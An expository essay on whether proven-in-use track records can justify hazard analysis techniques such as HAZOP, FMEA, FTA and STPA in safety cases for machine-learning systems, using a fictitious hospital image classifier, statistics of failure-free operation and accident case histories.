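# Can proven-in-use arguments justify safety analysis techniques for machine-learning systems?

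## What does a safety case claim when it relies on a hazard analysis?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The system's developer or operator writes it, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In the United Kingdom, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*), and makers of cars and medical devices write them too.

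A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. An infusion pump that delivers too much insulin is in a hazardous state even if a nurse notices in time. Nobody can argue that a system is safe without first working out what could go wrong, so a safety case normally rests on a hazard analysis. The analysts normally follow a hazard analysis technique, which is a defined procedure for finding hazards, their causes and possible controls. Anyone who accepts the safety case is therefore also trusting the technique. Developers tend to defend that trust by pointing out that engineers have long used the technique. It is much less clear that this defence works when the system contains machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

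### A hospital image classifier

Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe a fictitious system small enough to think through in full. When a patient's record calls for a diagnosis from an image, a scanner takes the image, conventional software pre-processes it, and a neural network classifies it. The result is then added to the record. The network has three possible outputs. Re-Image requests another scan, Treatment starts a course of treatment with unpleasant and possibly serious side effects, and All-Clear means no further action is needed. The network does not change after training, so the same image always produces the same output.

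The example is awkward because the classifier has no safe default, whereas a railway signal can fail to red. Re-Image causes a healthy patient some worry and delays a sick patient's care. Treatment harms healthy patients, and All-Clear sends sick patients home. Alexander and colleagues admit that the system is unrealistically simple, but they argue that if engineers cannot show that it is safe, they have little chance of doing so for autonomous cars.

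*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazardous scenario as a combination of an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision. For the classifier, one hazardous scenario is that the system is reading a scan, the patient needs treatment, and the system returns All-Clear. The description leaves out the system's internal picture of the world, because a wrong picture is a possible cause of the hazard and not part of it.

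### Four techniques

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the design one function or flow at a time and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each. Each pairing suggests a deviation from the intended behaviour. The team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what already guards against it, and records the answers in a table. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies a closely related method, SHARD, to a robot that holds patients in position during breast imaging. SHARD has five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value), and the paper stresses that the method works only as well as the analysts' imagination in applying them. For the classifier, a team could apply "less" to the flow of images into the neural network. The network might receive less of the organ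 than the scanner captured, because a cropping step cut off one edge, and return All-Clear for tissue that was missing from its input.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the system's parts and the ways each can fail, then traces each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. This produces a table of failure modes, usually with scores for prioritizing them. For example, if the link that files results in the hospital system's patient records attaches a result to the wrong record, a healthy patient starts treatment and the patient who needed it goes without.

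Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The analyst puts the event at the top of a tree and repeatedly asks what would have to be true for it to happen, joining causes with AND and OR. The smallest combinations that suffice are called minimal cut sets. For example, suppose the top event is "a patient who needs treatment goes home with an All-Clear", and a human checks one in every *x* results, an arrangement that Alexander and colleagues discuss. One cut set is that the network misses the disease and nobody checks that result. Another is that the network misses it, a human checks the result, and the human misses it too. If the network misses with probability *p* and the human with probability *q*, and if the hospital picks results to check at random and the two kinds of miss are independent, the chance of the top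 event for such a patient is *p*[(1 − 1/*x*) + *q*/*x*]. If *x* is 20 and the human never errs, 95 per cent of the network's misses still get through. FTA can produce useful results like this, but only for a hazard that somebody has already thought of, because the analyst has to supply the top event.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the newest of the four. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions in a model of who or what controls what. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to loss. A control action can be unsafe because the controller fails to provide it, provides it when doing so creates a hazard, provides it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. In the hospital, the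 classifier's output is a control action on the patient's care. If a patient's scans always come out slightly blurred, the classifier correctly returns Re-Image after every scan, and treatment never starts even though no part has failed.

STPA was developed for accidents of that last kind. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs were expected to produce false signals as they deployed, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas argue that FMEA, FTA and HAZOP all split a system into parts or chains of events, and so cope badly with harm caused by interactions. They are advocating their own technique, but the mammography study is consistent with their argument. After applying both SHARD and STPA, Stefanakos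 and colleagues traced many of their hazards to mistimed actions and misread system states, with no component failure involved. A strict FMEA of the classifier would have no row for the Re-Image loop. The hazards a team lists therefore depend partly on the technique it chooses.

### Where the technique sits in the argument

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote reusable argument templates for Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory. The templates are for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, and one covers hazard analysis. They argue that a hazard analysis counts as complete and valid if suitably qualified and experienced people follow appropriate methods. They break this argument into three claims about the analysis's inputs and three about its outputs.

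| Claim | Evidence in the template |
|---|---|
| **Inputs** | |
| The risk criteria are adequate | Approved matrices of likelihood against severity; wider research on what risk people will tolerate |
| The process is appropriate | Verified checklists; provenance of existing methods; justification of simulation tools; review of simulation set-up |
| The people are competent | Background, qualifications, training |
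| **Outputs** | |
| The analysis identifies all relevant scenarios | Review minutes; simulation results; incident reports from operation; analysis of the operating conditions |
| It identifies all credible causes | Review minutes; simulation results; incident reports; cause and consequence analysis |
| It identifies all potential controls | Review minutes; simulations of how well controls work; feedback from service; lists of controls with a review of their practicality |

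For the classifier, the risk criteria would have to specify how to weigh an unnecessary course of treatment against a delayed one. The competent people would have to include clinicians, safety engineers and someone who knows this type of neural network.

The hazard analysis technique supports the claim that the process is appropriate. The relevant item of evidence is, in full, "provenance of existing methods such as Hazops, STPA". This appeals to the methods' history, meaning where they came from and what has happened to them since. The template does not specify how much history is enough, or on what kinds of system. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that checklists and experience from earlier systems may need adaptation for autonomous ones. They also list the difficulty of justifying completeness among the defeaters (stated reasons to doubt a claim, which the developer must answer or accept).

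Before the system enters service, the output claims offer only limited protection against a poor technique, because incident reports and service feedback do not exist yet. Simulation can reveal problems nobody expected, but only within what its builders chose to simulate. The remaining evidence is the minutes of review meetings, which appear under all three output claims, but reviewers mostly work from the list that the technique produced.

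### What a missing hazard does to the rest

Hawkins works through a small safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument addresses each hazard in the hazard log, the project's running list of hazards. The log lists three: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Each gets its own claim and, eventually, its own evidence. Hawkins then challenges the argument because the log omits allergy, even though experience with earlier pumps had shown that some patients are allergic to the materials.

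Let *L* be the set of hazards in the log and *H* the set of hazards that matter. The evidence shows that the developer has every hazard in *L* under control. The conclusion that the pump is safe follows only if *H* is a subset of *L*, and more evidence about infection, however good, cannot show that it is. If *H* is not a subset of *L*, the claim about infection still holds, but the evidence does not support claims that depend on the list being complete, such as that the developer has dealt with all hazards, that the safety requirements are complete, or that the remaining risk is tolerable.

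A gap like this is also hard to see from inside the project. Engineers derive safety requirements from hazards and tests from requirements, so if nobody lists the Re-Image loop, nobody sets a limit on repeat scans or tests for one. The finished safety case looks the same as it would if the loop could not happen. The allergy problem with Hawkins's pump was already known from other pumps, but engineers building a new kind of system have fewer earlier systems to learn from.

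The loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 shows how serious a gap in a hazard analysis can be. The official review, which Hawkins quotes, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. The review blamed careless work, so the accident isn't evidence against any particular technique. Carelessness is in a way the easier problem, because an assessor can look for it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers who follow no systematic method cannot be highly certain of having missed no significant risk. That seems right, but following a systematic method is only a minimum. A careful team can follow one exactly and still miss hazards that it doesn't prompt them to look for.

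Hawkins defends the completeness of the log with a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust one element of the main argument. He cites a rigorous and clearly defined process, qualified people and thorough review, and adds a scheme for reporting new hazards once the pump is in use. Reporting helps later patients, but the reports come too late to inform the decision to deploy. That decision still relies on the process, and therefore on the analysis technique.

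Even work on how to argue from a hazard analysis can leave the technique itself unjustified. In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) offer an argument pattern for FTA, FMEA and STPA that follows the reasoning used in each technique. In their example, a train door controller, the unwanted event is that the train departs with open doors. One cut set is a faulty optical encoder together with faulty infrared sensors. The argument links this cut set to a requirement, a redesign with more robust sensors, and a check that the redesign works. This is better than citing a whole fault tree as a single piece of evidence, and four of the six student groups who tried an early version could use it directly. But the pattern starts from the results of the analysis. "The adequacy of evidence itself is out of scope here," they write. They also set aside published weaknesses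 of FTA and FMEA and leave to future work how to argue that someone has applied a technique in a trustworthy way, so a developer who follows the pattern must still give the assessor a reason to trust the technique.

### What developers offer in support of a technique

The obvious reason to trust a hazard analysis technique would be a measurement of how many hazards it finds, but developers seldom have one. Habli and colleagues observe that nobody has established how effective most safety activities are, because effectiveness is so hard to measure. Developers usually offer one or both of two substitutes.

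One way to justify a hazard analysis technique is a proven-in-use argument, which appeals to its track record. People may rely on the technique because others have used it long enough, in comparable conditions, with few or no failures. The other way is a critical review, in which competent people examine the technique's assumptions, scope and prompts and judge whether it suits the class of system at hand. One kind of support can be stronger than the other. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, published safety objectives for autonomous systems. Its working group had compared them with peer-reviewed documents and checked its frameworks against alternatives, which is a form of critical review. A number of projects had also applied the objectives. But the group did not yet judge them "proven through use", and said that their theoretical justification was much stronger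 than their practical one.

Either kind of support has to establish that the technique is adequate. A technique is adequate if competent analysts using it on this class of system find enough of the hazards that matter for the decision at hand. The definition specifies competent analysts to separate the technique's faults from the analyst's. It specifies the class of system because a HAZOP can be adequate for an insulin pump and inadequate for a neural network. How much is enough depends on the decision. A hospital that wants the classifier to offer a radiologist a second opinion can accept a less complete hazard list than one that lets it start treatment unaided.

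The phrase "proven in use" is more familiar as a claim about components, which is easily confused with a claim about techniques. Suppose the hospital's safety case says "we rely on proven technology". This might be a claim about a component, that the scanner has run for ten years in many hospitals with very few faults. Standards attach conditions to such a claim, on the amount of use and on how similar the conditions of use were. The sentence could also be a claim about the technique used to analyse the whole system, including the scanner and the network, that the team used HAZOP, which engineers have relied on for decades. Neither claim supports the other, because the scanner's record is not evidence that HAZOP brings out the hazards of a neural network, and HAZOP's long history gives no failure rate for the scanner. Their failures also differ, since a scanner breakdown stops the clinic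 and is logged, while a hazard missed by a HAZOP is just absent from its table.

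## What does proven in use require of a component, and how much use is enough?

The proven-in-use argument comes from the reuse of components. An engineer building a safety system often wants to use an existing part with years of service, but whose makers did not develop it to the standard that now applies. The hospital's scanner could be such a part. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, give three typical cases: commercial off-the-shelf products, products certified under another standard, and products certified for less demanding safety work. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) deals with a similar case, an instrument that its user knows well but that nobody has formally assessed.

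### What the standards require

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It grades those functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100,000 hours. Each further level divides the limit by ten, down to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. Developers normally claim a SIL for software by following the standard's development methods. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes the alternative of showing that the item has already accumulated many hours of safe operation.

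Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reprints IEC's 2005 summary of the requirements for proven in use. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, the developer must use analysis and testing to show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the SIL. The claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis and adequate data collection. The assessment must also take into account the component's complexity, its novelty and the consequences of its failure. Even if the component has a very good record, the developer must calculate the rate of random hardware failures.

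The rules for software are stricter. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a supplement on pre-existing software, requires developers to document every combination of input data, execution sequence and timing that will occur in the new use. They must then show that those combinations occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency, on identical hardware. Even then, they can claim only SIL 1 or SIL 2.

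The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current, but IEC closed voting on a third edition of the software part on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition incorporates the 2016 supplement and extends that supplement to the grades of design integrity that correspond to SIL 3 and SIL 4. IEC has also revised the annex on the statistics of proven in use, adding explanations and examples. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) called the 2010 annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They had heard from assessors about developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and read off a SIL.

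Other industries have their own criteria for proven in use. For railway signalling at SIL 3 and 4, the 2003 edition of EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, along with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard does not explain these recommendations. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, covers proven in use in part 8, clause 14. According to Analog Devices, the 2018 edition uses the same statistics as IEC 61508 but accepts 70 per cent confidence, whereas IEC 61508 gives figures for 95 and 99 per cent.

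### Four conditions

These rules amount to four conditions: the item is unchanged, its conditions of use are comparable, people would have noticed and recorded its failures, and it has been used enough.

The component must be unchanged, and even a bug fix can violate this requirement. Schäbe and Braband usually count the fixed software as a different component, because the old record describes software that is no longer running. Retraining a neural network has the same effect. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that retraining can produce a different model even from the same data.

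An unchanged item can still fail in new surroundings. For the Ariane 5 rocket, engineers reused the unit that had tracked position and motion on Ariane 4, and they tested it less because of its record. Schäbe and Braband recount that on the first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5's greater horizontal acceleration caused an error in a data conversion. The programmers had left the conversion unprotected because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that the value could not get large enough to cause an error. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the autopilot misread their diagnostic output as flight data.

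Conditions of use can also change even if the equipment is not moved. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only if the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice before they could type that fast, so a failure-free record from the early months would have covered only slower typing.

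Sometimes nobody knows which operating conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of operation with GPS signals available would not have revealed the problem.

Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected, including failures that another fault masks. Field data rarely meets this standard. The problems Analog Devices lists include backup systems that hide failures, minor failures that nobody reports, software glitches that disappear before anyone can reproduce them, and units counted as in service while they sit in a storeroom. The hospital's classifier would do badly on this requirement because the hospital may learn of a wrong All-Clear months later or never.

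### How many hours are enough

The usual calculation assumes that failures occur at random and at a constant average rate. Schäbe and Braband argue that this can hold for software, even though software gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs in the same state, because the inputs themselves are random. A fault is in the program from the start, but it causes a failure only when a particular sequence of inputs occurs. Using a theorem by Grigelionis, they show that if many independent faults are each triggered rarely and at random, the failures together approximate a Poisson process, the standard model for independent events at a constant rate. The result depends on a stable environment and unchanged software.

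Suppose, then, that a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to a small number α:

e^(−λ*t*) = α, so λ = −ln(α)/*t*

The upper bound on the failure rate at confidence 1 − α is −ln(α)/*t*, where *t* is the number of failure-free hours. If the true rate were any higher, the probability of *t* hours without a failure would have been below α. For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the bound is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours.

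One million failure-free hours therefore support a claim of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. A target of 10⁻⁸ needs about 300 million hours, which is 34,000 years for a single unit, or three and a half years for 10,000 units running continuously. In the table below, the figures for 95 and 99 per cent confidence are from Ladkin and Littlewood, and those for 70 per cent come from the same formula.

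| Limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 120,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 1.2 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 12 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 120 million | 300 million | 460 million |

The table uses the most lenient rate that each SIL allows. Analog Devices reads IEC's own table as using the strictest rate, possibly because a component is only part of a safety function and should account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole. This makes every requirement ten times larger, so SIL 2 needs 30 million hours at 95 per cent confidence. Schäbe and Braband, however, take the SIL 1 requirement to be 300,000 hours. A developer and an assessor would do well to agree on which rate to use before counting hours.

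EN 50129's million hours are few by comparison. They support only a failure rate thirty times higher than the SIL 3 limit, so a railway claim must rest mostly on the safety analysis and other evidence. ISO 26262's 70 per cent confidence level is also a weaker test, because a component whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30 per cent chance of producing the required clean record, compared with 5 per cent under the stricter rule.

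Schäbe and Braband use the Therac-25 to show that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. From rough assumptions about the number of machines and patients, they estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 flawless hours before the first accident. That is a sixth of what SIL 1 requires, and it puts an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour on the failure rate. By January 1987, the machines had run for about 100,000 hours with six accidents, a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The match is partly luck because the estimates are rough, but the clean record did not rule out a failure rate as high as the one that followed.

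If one failure has occurred, the bound depends on the probability of seeing at most one failure, which is e^(−λ*t*)(1 + λ*t*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ*t* = 4.74, so a million hours with one failure support a bound of only 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a target of 10⁻⁸ needs 474 million hours instead of 300 million. For *f* failures, the bound is the matching point of the chi-squared distribution with 2*f* + 2 degrees of freedom, divided by 2*t*. Analog Devices reports that some engineers reject this allowance for failures caused by design faults and would fix the fault and start again. Because a fix changes the component and resets the count to zero, the developer has to choose between keeping a known fault with a somewhat weaker claim and losing most of the record.

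Poor reporting weakens the bound in a similar way. The fraction *r* of failures that users report is usually unknown. A log with no failures limits only the rate of reported failures, *r*λ, so the bound on λ becomes −ln(α)/(*rt*). If users report one failure in ten, a million hours with no reported failures support a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, not 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The classifier acts once per scan, so counting scans makes more sense than counting hours. If it fails with probability *p* on each relevant scan, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and for small *p* the bound is again about 3/*n*. If the hospital will accept one false All-Clear per 10,000 patients who need treatment, it has to observe 30,000 such patients without a false All-Clear. Healthy patients don't count towards this total, so if one scan in a hundred comes from a patient who needs treatment, the hospital needs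 about three million scans.

### When past and future use differ

Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in the new use to be "Not merely similar; but identical" to the distribution in past use. They give the example of software that stops performing its safety function in maintenance mode, which a special combination of inputs switches on. The operating history contains no such inputs, because nobody considered maintenance part of normal use. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time, however good its record.

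Ladkin and Littlewood also consider a client who wants to claim SIL 3 for an operating system, based on logs of 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than enough hours, but they cannot see how anyone would show that the future inputs match the past ones. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything it has received since it started up, and a complete history of inputs, with its exact timing, will almost never occur twice.

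Schäbe and Braband are less strict and think it is enough that the assumptions are plausible and hold approximately, provided the environments are similar and typical of this kind of use. If Ladkin and Littlewood's rule were applied strictly, almost no complex software could qualify.

The disagreement is easier to settle with numbers. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work out what a mismatch costs for a machine-learning component that recognizes stop signs. Let *p*ᵢₙ be the bound on its failure probability within the conditions that the tests covered, and let *p*ₒᵤₜ be the share of uses outside those conditions, for instance because a car tested for German roads crosses into France. Nobody can test everything that lies outside, so they assume the worst, that the component fails there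 every time:

*p* ≤ *p*ᵢₙ(1 − *p*ₒᵤₜ) + *p*ₒᵤₜ

In their example the component may miss at most 0.2 per cent of stop signs. If 0.05 per cent of uses fall outside the tested conditions, the tests have to show a miss rate of about 0.15 per cent, which is a manageable correction. But *p*ₒᵤₜ usually rests partly on expert judgement, and if it exceeds the target, no amount of good experience inside the tested conditions can support the claim under this worst-case assumption. The classifier's target is one in 10,000, so the claim would fail if one relevant scan in 5,000 came from an unfamiliar type of scanner.

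Familiar inputs can also raise the failure probability if they become more common. If no kind of input is more than *k* times as frequent in the new use as in the old, the failure probability can rise at most *k*-fold. A hospital where patients with metal implants are ten times as common as in the hospitals on record should therefore claim a limit on failure probability ten times higher than the record supports, unless it has separate evidence about implants.

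Approximate similarity can be enough for a modest target, where a few unfamiliar cases in every ten thousand make little difference. At SIL 3 and 4, the target failure rates are so low that "similar" has to mean nearly what Ladkin and Littlewood mean by "identical".

### Combining a record with earlier evidence

The calculations so far ignore everything else the developer knows. They require as many failure-free hours from a component that a careful team designed, tested and partly verified as from one of unknown origin. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure probability is before the component enters service, and updates it as experience comes in. The prior is the weak point, because few assessors can honestly specify a whole distribution. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising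 Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) warns that off-the-shelf priors add unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. One simple form needs only a statement such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the probability of failure per demand is no more than 10⁻⁵". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

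Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let *p*\* be the limit that the component has to meet, which is larger than ε. The least favourable prior places all of θ exactly at ε. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*\*, where an unacceptable component has the best chance of getting through *n* demands without failing. After *n* failure-free demands, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence that the component meets the limit of at least

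θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*\*)^*n*]

If θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁵ and *p*\* = 10⁻⁴, about 8,300 failure-free demands raise the confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, whereas the earlier calculation needed 30,000. The two kinds of confidence differ slightly, since the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief and the earlier one describes how often a method would give a wrong answer. If the assessor starts at only 50 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes about 32,700 demands, so the prior evidence does not reduce the number needed. If the prior statement concerns only the target itself, so that ε equals *p*\*, the two powers cancel and the confidence stays at θ however long the component runs without failure. The developer therefore needs good reason to believe that the component is much better than required.

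Zhao and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks that do not change in operation. They define the probability of failure as the network's generalization error, which is the share of inputs it misclassifies, weighted by how often each input occurs in real use. Evidence from development supplies the prior, and failure-free operation then strengthens it.

They illustrate how verification could supply the prior. Around each input that the network classifies correctly, a verification tool tries to prove that the classification stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance. If these safe regions cover all but a fraction ε of the possible inputs, and all inputs are equally likely, the failure probability is at most ε. The assessor then chooses θ to allow for doubts, such as whether the tool has a bug or a nearby input really belongs to a different class. The illustration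 uses one-dimensional inputs. Covering most of the input space with safe regions would be far harder for medical images, which have many thousands of dimensions.

The 2020 paper is a proposal with numerical examples and no case study of a real system. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that setting θ rigorously is an open problem. Their calculation also makes the usual assumptions that demands are independent and that neither the network nor the mix of inputs changes. They point to extensions for a replaced system and for a change in use, but the version they apply to neural networks covers neither. It reduces the amount of experience a developer needs, but that experience must still come from the same network and the same mix of inputs.

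In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) address where the prior should come from by combining an estimate of how often different inputs occur with measurements of how robust the classifier is around them. They estimate what proportion of a region the classifier gets wrong. This is more realistic than requiring proof that the region contains no errors, since the model will make some errors anyway. They tried the approach on benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

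Dong and colleagues set the classifier's reliability requirement by working down from the whole system, using an extended form of HAZOP and then FTA. The requirement therefore covers only the misclassifications that the analysts recognized as dangerous.

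## Can a record of use show that an analysis technique works?

Developers who cite the long history of HAZOP or FTA are making a proven-in-use argument about a procedure that people carry out. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) explains why developers end up making this kind of argument for quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which uses FTA and similar techniques to estimate how often accidents will happen. Decision-makers need the estimate before any accident, so nobody can check it directly. Developers instead claim to have done the assessment properly, and support the claim with arguments about QRA in general and experience from past projects. A list of hazards is also needed before any accident, so nobody can check it directly either.

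An assessor has to decide what counts as a use of a technique, and what counts as a failure, before applying to it the four conditions used for components.

### Uses and failures

The natural way to measure the use of an analysis technique is to count analyses, in each of which a team applies the technique to one design and produces one list of hazards. Neither the technique's age nor the operating hours of the analysed systems can replace this count. Engineers have used FTA since the Minuteman missile and Boeing 747 projects of the 1960s, but Rae and colleagues argue that a discipline matures by finding and correcting its weaknesses, and that QRA has had little empirical testing or critical review. A team that applies HAZOP to an insulin pump design has used HAZOP once, even if 10,000 of those pumps then run for a year and accumulate nearly 88 million operating hours.

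An analysis technique fails each time the analysts using it miss a hazard that matters. This can happen many times in one analysis, and probably always happens at least once when the system is complex. The developer is therefore claiming that the technique misses few hazards, not that it misses none. To test that claim, someone would need a complete list of hazards to compare with the analysis, and a project that had such a list would not need the technique.

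### Who notices a missed hazard

When a HAZOP team misses a hazard, a designer may find it later in the project, a tester may trigger it, or an operator may encounter it after years of service. Otherwise it stays hidden until an accident. The miss enters the record only if whoever notices the hazard connects it with the original analysis and tells someone who is keeping count.

Suppose a team applied HAZOP to the hospital's image classifier and missed the loop in which a patient's scans keep coming out blurred and the classifier returns Re-Image each time. A radiographer who sees the same patient for the fourth time will probably try another scanner or call the IT department. The patient gets treated, and the missed loop does not appear in HAZOP's record of use.

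Many missed hazards never cause harm, because the circumstances that would trigger them don't arise. Rae and colleagues give the example of a QRA that predicts one accident every million years. If the plant runs for its forty-year life without an accident, that provides negligible evidence that the prediction was correct. Even if the true rate were one accident every thousand years, the plant would have a 96 per cent chance of getting through those forty years without one. In other cases, a safeguard that engineers installed for a different reason prevents the harm but also hides the failure of the analysis.

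Even an accident may not be evidence against the technique. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) cites an estimate that in about 20 per cent of accidents, the safety work missed a hazard it could reasonably have been expected to identify. Someone has to separate those accidents from the rest, and many investigators have no reason to ask which analysis technique the designers used.

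People can easily mistake missing reports for good results. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, a NASA report gave a 99 per cent probability that no insulating foam would come off a particular area of the fuel tank. According to Rae and Alexander, the calculation counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no loss, although on many of them nobody had observed or recorded the foam's condition. The accident investigation later estimated a 10 per cent chance of losing the piece of foam that struck the wing. An argument that HAZOP works because few people have reported its failures has the same weakness.

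A better test would compare the hazards that occurred over the system's lifetime with the causes that analysts identified. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that such studies are difficult in practice, and that researchers often compare techniques with each other instead.

### What an accident-free project is worth

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how weak the evidence from a record of use is. Suppose every project has 40 hazards that matter. A good technique misses 4 of them and a poor one misses 18. Each missed hazard has a 0.001 chance of causing an accident during the system's life that people observe and attribute to that hazard. The hazards act independently, and accidents from other causes are equally likely whichever technique the team used.

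The chance that no missed hazard causes an observed accident is 0.999⁴, or 99.6 per cent, with the good technique and 0.999¹⁸, or 98.2 per cent, with the poor one. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the evidence should change an assessor's odds:

0.999⁴ / 0.999¹⁸ = 0.999⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.014

An assessor who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would move from 50 per cent confidence in the good technique to about 50.35 per cent.

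If projects are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The number of accident-free projects needed to favour the good technique by a factor of ten is

*n* = ln(10) / [−14 ln(0.999)] ≈ 165

Even the good technique has only a 52 per cent chance of completing 165 projects without an observed accident. The poor technique has a 5.1 per cent chance, so an assessor using the usual 95 per cent confidence level could not quite rule it out after 165 accident-free projects and would need 167. Showing at the same confidence level that a technique misses no more than 4 hazards per project would take about 750 accident-free projects.

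The result depends heavily on the 0.001 chance that a missed hazard causes an observed accident. If the chance is 0.01, 17 projects are enough for a factor of ten, and if it is 0.0001, about 1,645 are needed. An industry with several layers of protection and very few accidents therefore learns least about its analysis techniques from its safety record. Poor reporting has the same effect, because it lowers the chance that anyone will observe the accident or connect it with the missed hazard.

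Real projects are also less independent than the calculation assumes. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, a device called a blowout preventer should have sealed the well. Its control system alone had a 472-page quantitative risk assessment. Rae and Alexander report that investigators traced the device's failure to a buckled pipe that was hard to cut. The risk assessment had not considered this, and the investigators thought most analyses of similar systems probably omitted it too. If many teams miss the same hazard and none of their systems meets the conditions that trigger it, counting each project as a separate success exaggerates the evidence.

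### Analyses that could not have found the problem

Rae and Alexander call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people more confidence in safety than its ability to reveal real problems justifies. In the worst case, the activity could not have revealed the problem at all. They found several examples in the history of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. Two of these batteries failed in January 2013, one causing a fire on a parked aircraft and the other an emergency landing. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had CT-scanned every battery to look for debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings. Investigators found that the scanner's resolution settings made both impossible to see. The inspections therefore provided no evidence that those defects were absent, however many batteries passed.

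The hazard analysis had a similar problem. In 2006, GS Yuasa drove a nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, the company concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others or start a fire. Thales, which designed the subsystem containing the batteries, relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its FTA and FMEA. The resulting safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent with smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration both reviewed the analysis, and neither found the mistake. Both battery failures happened within the first 52,000 flight hours. If the assessment had been right, the chance of even one such event in that time would have been less than 1 in 190,000.

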